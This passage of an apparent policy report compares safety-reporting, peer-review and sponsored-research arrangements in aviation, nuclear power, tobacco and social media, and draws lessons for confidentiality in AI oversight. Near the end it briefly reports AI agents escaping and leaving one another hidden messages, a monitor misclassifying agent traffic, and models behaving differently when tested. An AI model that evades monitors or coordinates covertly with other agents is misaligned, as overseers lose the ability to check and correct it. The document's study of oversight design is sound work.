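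The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) explains that a board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives approves every analysis of the shared data, so an airline cannot run any search it likes. Airlines remove the names of crews and companies before sending their data. MITRE's analysts combine the data, and each airline can compare its own record with an industry average.

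Pooling data can reveal problems that a single airline would miss. One early study of false or excessive warnings about high ground in northern California helped analysts find other places in the country with the same problem. Because the recorders log ordinary flights as well as bad ones, analysts can also calculate how often problems occur, which they cannot do with ASRS reports.

The pool still has gaps. In 2013 the programme received staff reports or other voluntary data covering 95% of large airlines' operations, but recorded flight data for only about 41%. One airline captured just 60% to 75% of its recordings because it lacked the staff to download the rest. The FAA and MITRE had no power to require better data and could only ask for it.

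The rule against punishment also keeps the data away from people who could use it well. The FAA did not let its safety inspectors see the confidential data. In the auditors' survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew the programme said that national trends would improve their oversight. An inspector might learn, for instance, that a problem at other airlines was likely to appear at the one under inspection. The FAA replied that the data was not meant for that purpose. In 2021, when the programme covered about 99% of airline operations, inspectors still could not see the national trends.

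In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's preliminary report counted 15,214 earlier occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically near the airport. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had such data but neither analysed it properly nor acted in time.

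The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* says that poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others contributed to the accident. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and put all of them in a public database. Publishing them is a sensible exception to confidentiality, because tracking equipment detects these encounters whether or not anyone wants to report them. A panel on AI could similarly publish counts of events that monitoring software detects and keep confidential the accounts that people volunteer.

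Even in that investigation, many people were afraid to talk to investigators and retaliation occurred despite promises, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators (FedScoop, *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, 2026).

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A similar fault had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned from it. After the accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share experience.

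About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other plants, who watch people work, interview them and read records. INPO then gives the plant's managers a detailed report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The public sees neither, but chief executives of nuclear companies have heard one another's ratings at INPO's annual meetings, which puts those with bad ratings under pressure from their peers.

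INPO cannot close a plant, but a bad rating can cost the plant's owner money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual insurer, has used INPO's ratings in setting premiums and required its members to belong to INPO. Federal law also requires the operators of all large reactors to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor if an accident exhausts the damaged plant's own liability insurance. Each company therefore has a strong financial reason to care how well the others run their plants.

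American plants became more reliable. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now has fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

Unlike INPO, the NRC can inspect a plant at any time, fine its operator and order the plant to shut down. Under 10 CFR 50.70, which Charnock and colleagues cite, the operator has to give resident inspectors office space and access equivalent to regular employees'. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An AI company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can limit where they go, but a plant operator cannot do that to an NRC inspector.

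Operators also have to report significant events. They usually have one hour to report a declared emergency, four or eight hours to report other urgent events, and 60 days to submit a written report explaining the cause and the correction. The NRC publishes most of these reports. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its regulations within 18 months, so some details may change.

The confidential and public systems overlap slightly. NRC inspectors can read INPO's reports at a plant, but they normally do not take copies. If they did, the public could request the copies as documents held by a federal agency.

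### Who can demand the reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for some of INPO's reports analysing events at nuclear plants. INPO had given the NRC these reports voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without permission. The NRC refused the request, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

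Under a test that courts had used since 1974, an agency could withhold such information if releasing it would probably make similar information harder for the government to obtain or cause substantial competitive harm to whoever supplied it. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information that companies had to provide. For information they provided voluntarily, the court set an easier test, which let an agency withhold anything the supplier would not customarily release to the public. INPO kept its reports private, so the NRC could withhold them.

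Critical Mass objected that an agency and an industry could now avoid public scrutiny by having companies volunteer what the agency could have demanded. The court answered that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the appeals court, dissented and wanted to keep the older test.

The objection is a strong one for AI. To avoid a fight, a regulator that could demand a company's failed safety tests might let the company submit them voluntarily. The regulator would receive the same files sooner, but under the 1992 rule the public would have had a weaker claim to them than if the regulator had demanded them.

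In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. The case began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the government how much individual shops received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

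This removed much of the difference between voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Under the 1974 test, a company that had to hand over its test results could not keep them from the public just by showing that it normally kept them secret. Now that, together with a promise of confidentiality from the agency, may be enough. A limit Congress added in 2016, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In a 2022 case about drug trials, a federal appeals court in New York held that the harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information.

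The Act covers federal agencies, so it would not give the public a right to the UN Panel's files. The state AI laws exempt incident reports from state public-records rules. A panel that wants the public to see any of its files therefore has to write its publication rule before it accepts evidence, because it cannot count on a court to release them later.

### Candour and public accountability

The aviation and nuclear programmes use confidentiality to protect different things.

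| Programme | Who supplies the evidence | What confidentiality protects | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual staff | The identity of the people involved | Alerts and reports without names | Selected reports without names |
| ASIAS | Mainly airlines | The airline's data and its crews | Combined results, which its inspectors cannot use freely | No routine access to the confidential data |
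| INPO | Plant operators | Each plant's evaluation and rating | A chance to read evaluations at the plant | No routine access |

ASRS gives the public the most because it publishes what happened while hiding who made the mistake. INPO's secrecy is harder to defend, because people who live near a nuclear plant have an obvious interest in knowing that experts gave it a poor rating. INPO's defenders can answer that its evaluators would write more cautiously if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that residents can read the NRC's public inspection reports instead. This answer depends on having a competent regulator that publishes its own findings, since the public would otherwise have to trust an organisation that the industry pays for.

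An AI panel could follow ASRS more closely than INPO. It could keep the engineer's name secret and publish an account of how the agent escaped. Removing the company's name would be less effective than it is in aviation, because there are so few frontier AI companies that readers could often guess which one was involved. The panel should explain this limit to people before they file a report.

Confidential programmes also depend on others to act on the reports. NASA says ASRS has no direct authority to correct safety problems. In November 2018, after the first of two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an American captain complained in an ASRS report that the aircraft's flight manual was inadequate. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the second crash.

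INPO had the same problem at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant's management for years before the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in March 1987. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The plant stayed closed for about two years. INPO's criticism helped to change the management, but only after the NRC's shutdown meant the company could no longer ignore it.

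Compulsory powers can fail too, and they are of little use if the regulator's staff are too few or too poorly informed to use them. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's resident inspectors had prevented it. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that FAA inspectors struggled to get safety data from the airline, and that some did not know they could request it.

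These cases give reason to doubt that confidential reporting alone would work for AI. A panel that could only receive private reports and offer advice would resemble INPO before the shutdown at Peach Bottom. The panel would need the backing of an authority that learned of serious incidents independently and could stop a training run or the use of a model.

### Would rivals cooperate?

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because nuclear companies knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. When they founded INPO, most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they also had little to lose by helping one another.

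AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors. A detailed incident report could reveal how a company trains its models or what its next one can do, and a rival could use an admitted failure in its advertising. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies might fear disclosing proprietary information to competitors.

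Airlines are the best evidence that competitors can share information. They compete on price over the same routes but still pool their flight data. They share an interest in safety because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general, and MITRE prevents them from seeing one another's records. INPO also kept working after many American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s.

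AI companies share some of this interest, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But the interest is weaker if a company thinks that it would gain customers from the company at fault, or that getting ahead of its rivals matters more than the industry's reputation. A company that expects its rivals to hide their incidents also has a reason to hide its own.

Pooling would also be technically harder. With 40 airlines in a pool, an average reveals little about any one of them. If only two AI companies report an incident rate to a panel, and the panel publishes the average, each can work out the other's rate from its own. With three or four companies, each can still work out the average of the rest. The panel might have to give companies broad ranges and keep the exact figures for its own analysis.

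A legal duty to report serious incidents would make it less risky for a company to tell the panel voluntarily about its near misses. Every company would have to report the same kinds of incident, so a candid company would stand out less.

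## Tobacco, vehicle emissions and social media: research that companies fund or host

A panel may also want scientists to study companies' evidence directly, which may require the companies' money or permission. Tobacco companies, vehicle makers and Facebook have supported outside research on their products. How independent each arrangement was depends partly on who chose the questions, held the data, paid for the research and could publish the results.

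### The cigarette makers' research council

By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American cigarette makers ran a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to fund research on tobacco and health. The body they founded to do this, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, had a board of outside scientists who awarded grants to researchers at universities and hospitals.

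Most grant holders kept their own data and published what they found, and much of their work was good science. But a lot of it concerned the basic biology of disease and could not show whether cigarettes caused it. Even when individual studies were honest, the programme helped to mislead the public, because the companies told smokers that the question was still open and that they were paying scientists to answer it.

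The Council also ran "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. The companies' lawyers chose these projects, partly to find scientists who could testify for the industry in court. In its lawsuit against the industry, the US Department of Justice (2003) described in its proposed findings how Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other companies approved the lawyers' recommendations. The filing presented only the government's case, but the court largely accepted it. Judge Gladys Kessler found in her *Final Opinion* of August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for about fifty years. She wrote that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*). The *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held the companies liable under an anti-racketeering law. The order did not apply to the Council, which had closed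 after a legal settlement in 1998.

The Council sometimes tried to influence publication too. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke in the early 1970s, testified that a Council official and a lawyer pressed him not to call the resulting growths cancer. The Council had replaced his original grant, which let him publish freely, with a contract that gave it more control.

### Who wrote the reassuring reviews

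Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, tested whether ties to the tobacco industry were associated with particular conclusions. They found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 by searching two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Assessors who did not know who had written or funded a review rated its quality. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they had received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

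| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known affiliation | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* described authors affiliated with the industry as 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjustment for other features of the reviews. Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 16 to 477, mainly because only two reviews by affiliated authors did not conclude that passive smoking is harmless.

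Even the low end of that range is a very strong association. A review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not predict its conclusion once Barnes and Bero controlled for affiliation. A careful reader therefore could not have identified the slanted reviews by looking for poor quality. Funding statements would not have helped much either, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

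### An institute with two kinds of sponsor

The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, also takes money from an industry whose products do harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980 to produce research that both could trust. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must approve its board, according to the institute's slides, but the board then appoints the scientific committees without consulting either.

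According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, sponsors help to shape a five-year plan but have no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies. One committee invites applications, chooses among them and follows the research. A separate committee, which did not help choose the study, reviews the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The Institute publishes both the report and the commentary, whether the results are good or bad for its sponsors.

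These rules still allow companies some influence. The Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy (2023) allows sponsors' employees to serve on a committee that advises it on new technologies and fuels, as long as that committee has no role in selecting or reviewing studies. This seems sensible, since engineers at a car company may know about a new fuel years before academics do.

### Checking the Six Cities study

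The Institute's best-known work began with a dispute over confidential data. In 1993, Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this result when it set limits on fine particles in 1997.

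Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised participants confidentiality and refused to publish their records. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters in Washington handing out fliers that accused the university of hiding "secret" data. Both sides had a reasonable point, because critics could not check a study that was about to cost industry a great deal of money, and participants had given details of their health and habits on the understanding that strangers would not read them.

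In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the Institute to have someone else reanalyse the data. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes what followed:

1. The Institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the study, but not everyone with an opinion. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research.
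2. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The experts ruled out close collaborators of the original researchers and people whose research served a campaign for or against the new limits. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski.
3. In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. The team had to work on a secure computer system and return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers could comment on the results but could not block them.
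4. The team presented its plan for public comment and took advice from a board whose members came from industry, government, universities and a trade union.
5. Auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records, and the team then repeated the published calculations.
6. The team tried other statistical methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out.
7. Reviewers who had not overseen the project examined the results, and the Institute published their commentary with the report in July 2000.

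The auditors found a few coding errors, which made no material difference. The team estimated that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city, compared with 26% in the original study. It also reanalysed a larger study by the American Cancer Society and got 18%, compared with the original 17%.

The last tests produced results less favourable to the EPA. In the larger study, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team took account of sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant when the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years. The inclusion of these findings suggests that the report was not designed to defend the regulator.

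The reanalysis did not end the dispute. Harvard Magazine (2018) recalled the charge of "secret science" in the year that the EPA proposed a rule to restrict its use of studies whose data the public could not see. A court struck the rule down in 2021. The reanalysis took more than three years and appeared three years after the EPA had set the limits it was meant to test. An AI company might release several generations of models in that time.

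Its design would still suit an AI panel. In *HEI Oral Comments*, the Health Effects Institute advises seeking access to original data in a limited number of cases, where no comparable study using other data exists. Otherwise scientists can run a new study. AI companies' internal records often meet that condition, because nobody else can rerun an experiment on a model the company never released.

### How the Institute stands now

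As of 2000, the EPA typically supplied half of the Institute's money and 28 manufacturers supplied the other half. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the Institute's air-pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million (Health Effects Institute, 2025). The EPA's share of this combined funding fell from 45% to 30%. The agency also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy, which kept its share of the Institute's total income at 56%. The Institute spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier.

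The Institute still has government support. HigherGov, which republishes federal award data, lists a new EPA grant of $15 million for the five years from September 2025. At $3 million a year, this would partly restore the balance. Government funders also have interests, which can change with an election. The EPA files the grant under three of its goals, including clean air and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs".

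Nineteen vehicle and engine makers sponsor the Institute's research, so it could survive losing an angry sponsor. An AI version would lack that protection. If four AI companies paid for it equally, the departure of one would remove a quarter of the industry's contribution.

### Facebook's faulty data

Charitable foundations, rather than Facebook, paid for Social Science One, the company's first large research programme of this kind. Two academics, Gary King and Nate Persily, founded it in 2018 to give researchers access to Facebook's data. Facebook had no right to approve the results before publication.

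In early 2020, after long delays over privacy, Facebook released a large dataset on web links people had shared and viewed. In September 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match Facebook's published report on its most viewed posts. The company then admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. It apologised and called this a technical error.

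Even if the omission was accidental, it could have distorted any study of how Americans share news, because people with no clear politics may behave very differently from partisans. The researchers had chosen their questions freely and taken no money from Facebook, but they had to use a file that the company had prepared. Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook had released overlapping figures elsewhere.

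### The 2020 election studies

The next project went much further by running experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US presidential election. Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chaired Social Science One committees, led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. Facebook (2020) promised not to restrict the researchers' questions or conclusions, and agreed that they would document their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals. The company, which later renamed itself Meta, paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it.

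Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as its independent observer through more than 500 hours of meetings and 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but criticized the arrangement as "independence by permission". In his published assessment, which Times Higher Education reported, he wrote that this "is not independent at all".

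Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled each study's design, interpretation and final wording. But Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them test new features that might change how Facebook worked. The academics never held raw data on individual users. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, sometimes while sharing a screen, and the academics checked the code.

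Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this account, Meta declined an academic team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, which another team in the project was already using. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. A completeness rule would have helped in either case, because the academics could have looked for the data on a list.

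Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers suggested first finishing the papers they privately expected to show the smallest effects. The analysis for these papers was also the quickest, so the advice may have been innocent. The papers appeared in July 2023, and some headlines suggested that Facebook had not harmed politics after all. Papers from the project were still appearing in May 2025 (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025).

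Meta then presented the early results in its favour. Tech Policy Press quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, as writing that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Wagner objected that no serious researcher blames social media alone. The experiments also lasted only about three months, during an election campaign, when he thought polarisation was least likely to fall. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers were published, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and* (2023) stressed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", which made the company's reading of their work more persuasive. This comes close to corporate positioning, since the papers supported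 a narrower claim than many readers would have taken from the statement.

### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

In one of the first papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared users who kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm, with users who saw the newest posts first. On Facebook, users of the newest-first feed saw 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

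In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science*, which had published the paper, that Facebook had changed its algorithm during the experiment, adding emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. They estimated that these measures cut users' views of untrustworthy news by at least 24%. The comparison was therefore partly with an emergency version of the feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protected people from misinformation.

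Guess and colleagues stood by their results and noted that they had cautioned in the paper that the findings might not hold at other times. Facebook had also announced some of its temporary measures in 2020. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for the feeds as they were that autumn.

Going by the published figures, the criticism seems to weaken the finding on untrustworthy content but not overturn it. Without the measures, the newest-first feed would still have contained about 28% more of this content than the usual feed (1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28), assuming that the measures cut it by 24% in the usual feed throughout the experiment and did not affect the newest-first feed. To explain the whole 69% difference, the measures would have needed to cut it by about 41%. The effect on attitudes is harder to estimate, because nobody ran the experiment with the normal algorithm.

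A dated list of every change to the algorithm would have let the academics report this problem themselves. Scientists who study an AI model inside a company need a similar dated list of every change to the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, because a change partway through a test could alter its results.

### Europe's right of access

While these disputes continued, platforms closed or narrowed independent researchers' access to data, as Political Communication Report's *Letter from the Editor* (2026) describes. Meta, for example, replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, with a library that researchers use in a controlled environment.

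Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks that the platforms pose in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or measures to reduce those risks.

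If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides. The platform therefore cannot refuse a request because the question is awkward, which Meta could do when academics wanted to test new features.

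This right took effect in practice only on 29 October 2025, when detailed rules came into force. The rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to request, though each platform writes its own overview. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application, which meant the first decisions could come as late as the end of February 2026. Research takes much longer than that, so the system's scientific value is still hard to judge.

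The first enforcement concerned a simpler part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Platforms had owed researchers this data for about two years by then, which suggests that a legal right to data still needs a regulator willing to enforce it.

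Scientists have no comparable right to apply for an AI developer's unpublished records, and even the EU's scientific panel on AI can only ask the Commission to demand them.

### What made the work credible

The arrangements differed in more ways than their funding.

| Arrangement | Who chose the questions | Who held the data | Who paid | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco council grants | Scientists, from a programme that mostly avoided the main question | The scientists | Cigarette companies | Usually the scientists |
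| Tobacco special projects | Company lawyers | Varied by project | Cigarette companies | The scientists, though lawyers vetted some papers |
| Six Cities reanalysis | Outside experts and the analysts, after public comment | Harvard, which gave the analysts complete access | Mainly the EPA and the motor industry | The Institute |
| Social Science One | The researchers | Facebook, which prepared a file for them | Foundations | The researchers |
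| 2020 election studies | The academics, within Meta's limits | Meta | Meta, though the academics took nothing | The academics, after Meta's privacy and legal checks |
| Article 40 | The researchers, within the law's subject | The platform, which must give access | The researchers' own funders | The researchers, who must publish |

Control over the questions, the data and publication explains the results better than the source of the money does. The motor industry helped to pay for the Institute, which confirmed a finding against the industry's interests. Social Science One used no Facebook money and still produced misleading data. The Six Cities analysts could examine the original records, test whatever they thought important and rely on the Institute to publish. The academics in the election studies had similar freedom over the wording of their papers but much less over the data.

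The reviews of passive smoking are the strongest evidence against this conclusion. They drew on published studies, so no company could withhold the data, and other scientists could check every source. Their authors were also free, at least formally, to write what they liked. If control were all that mattered, the reviews should have been fairly reliable, but the authors' ties to the industry predicted the reviews' conclusions far better than the reviews' quality did.

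Barnes and Bero's figures cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, and its lawyers did look for friendly experts. Either way, readers would have received a slanted set of reviews. Choosing the scientists can be as effective as choosing the questions, and it doesn't require a company to edit the scientists' work.

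Selecting the scientists is therefore a fourth kind of control. The Six Cities reanalysis handled it best, with an open competition and critics among the overseers. The election project handled it less well. Social Science One's founders recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, and the two recruited from the same group. Wagner acknowledged that people could call these researchers "pre-vetted by Meta", although some were longstanding critics of the company.

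Money also matters more when the company can decide whether to pay again. A scientist with a single grant and a secure university post has less to lose from an unwelcome result than an evaluation firm that depends on next year's contract. Refusing payment removes that pressure, but only people with other income can afford to refuse, a point Wagner made about researchers outside the United States.

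Working without pay also does little to ensure an investigator's independence if the company controls the evidence. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach without payment, but OpenAI selected the first transcripts, much as Meta had controlled the data in 2020.

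## Confidentiality terms that protect secrets without hiding bad results

When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, its agreement with OpenAI let it describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in its private report. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the public report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. This outcome was acceptable largely because OpenAI redacted with some restraint, and a panel needs terms that would work even if a company showed no restraint.

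### Which secrets deserve protection

A company may want secrecy to protect trade secrets, its systems and model weights, dangerous knowledge about weapons, or its users' privacy. It may also want to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment. An agreement that covers all "non-public information" is far too broad because it serves all these purposes equally.

Trade secrets deserve protection when they are methods. A rival could save months by learning how a company trains its models, but it would gain much less from learning that a model failed a test. It is unclear whether the limit of thirty excerpts protected a method. Companies can train models on a rival's reasoning text, but a hundred short excerpts would be too few to help much. The excerpts might still have hinted at OpenAI's methods.

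Security details are often dangerous to publish only until the flaw is fixed. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring software misclassify an agent's traffic, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would check that traffic. Publishing this before Anthropic had fixed it could have helped a hacker or a misbehaving agent. After the fix, the account helps other companies look for the same mistake. The wait can be short. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed another gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR finding it.

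Secrecy is most justified for knowledge that helps people build weapons, because no software update will make a method for enhancing a virus safe to publish. But the company should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to disclose. SecureBio, for example, withholds biological information if it falls within a reference set called BioTIER, or after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments.

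Users' privacy is also a sound reason for confidentiality, and deleting names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it. However, a panel seldom needs to read users' conversations and more often needs to know how many of them triggered a safeguard.

Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason for confidentiality. A company should be able to get frank advice from its lawyers and keep it private, but copying a lawyer on an email that contains a test log does not make the log legal advice.

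Embarrassment does not justify keeping a result confidential. Companies rarely give it as their reason and tend to cite "commercial sensitivity" instead. A panel can ask whether the company would have objected to publishing a good result of the same kind. For example, the maker of the invented model Larch 3 published the model's score of 31% on network intrusion tasks, so it can hardly call the score of 56% on the same tasks a trade secret.

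### Three levels of access

These reasons concern different readers. A rival must not see a training method, but a biologist on a panel can see it without much harm. The agreement can therefore set three levels:

| Level | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | The list of tests and scores, incident totals, the panel's findings, and a mark wherever the panel left something out |
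| Full record | All panel members, on computers the panel controls | Transcripts, settings, incident reports, internal disagreements and the reasons for each judgement |
| Restricted material | A few cleared readers, on the company's premises | Working attack code, weapons methods, unfixed security flaws and the most valuable training methods |

Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a similar limit on what evaluators publish. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to state a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

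An outsider who reads the full record can judge the redactions as well as the report. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then published a review that also covered Anthropic's planned redactions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had made the results less reliable. The public could not read the redacted passages but could learn that an outside reviewer had read them and disagreed in places.

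American patent lawsuits offer a model for the restricted level. Charnock and colleagues describe how experts examine a company's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, where they cannot take copies and someone logs every inspection. Readers of AI records would also need to keep notes. The company's lawyers could check the notes before they are taken out of the building, but the lawyers would then learn what the readers suspect. It would be better to leave the notes with a third party both sides trust.

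At least two panel members should read the restricted material, so that the panel does not rely on one person's word. They would tell the other members what they read, what they asked for and did not get, and whether any of it changes the panel's conclusion. A company might still try to label everything awkward as restricted. The panel can discourage that by publishing the share of each company's records that only these readers may see.

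### Answering a question without moving the data

Sometimes nobody outside the company needs to see the records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes how companies want to protect their systems, while evaluators want to protect tests that a company could otherwise train its models to pass. SecureBio, for example, keeps some tasks private and gives companies only summary scores.

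Suppose that a panel wants to know what share of its AI agents' sessions a company monitored. It could find out like this:

1. The company describes the columns of its log and supplies invented rows in the same format.
2. The panel writes a short program to calculate the share and tries it on the invented rows.
3. The company checks that the program gives out nothing except the final percentage.
4. The program runs on the real log in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from interfering.
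5. The panel receives the percentage, with a signed record of which program ran on which file.

The signed record shows that the program ran properly, but not that the log was complete. The company could send the panel a hash of the log every night so that the panel could detect later changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a whole file, so if someone later deletes an entry from that night's log, its hash will no longer match the one the panel received. Hashes do not reveal events that the company never logged. Researchers have also broken into commercial enclaves several times, so the panel should not treat the signed record as proof.

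The panel would also have to limit repeated questions, because the difference between totals with and without one user reveals that user's data. Some discoveries require people to read the records themselves. A percentage would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages, because nobody would have known to ask for it.

### The clauses

Whether a company can hide bad results depends largely on how the agreement defines confidential information. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Amodei's proposal for Anthropic also allows a company to redact legally privileged and "commercially sensitive" information, though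 not findings that are merely unfavourable. Almost any bad safety result could reduce a company's sales, so the "commercially sensitive" category needs a limit. The agreement could state that a test's existence, date and score, and the company's threshold, are never commercially confidential. Europe's drug regulator generally treats trial results in much the same way.

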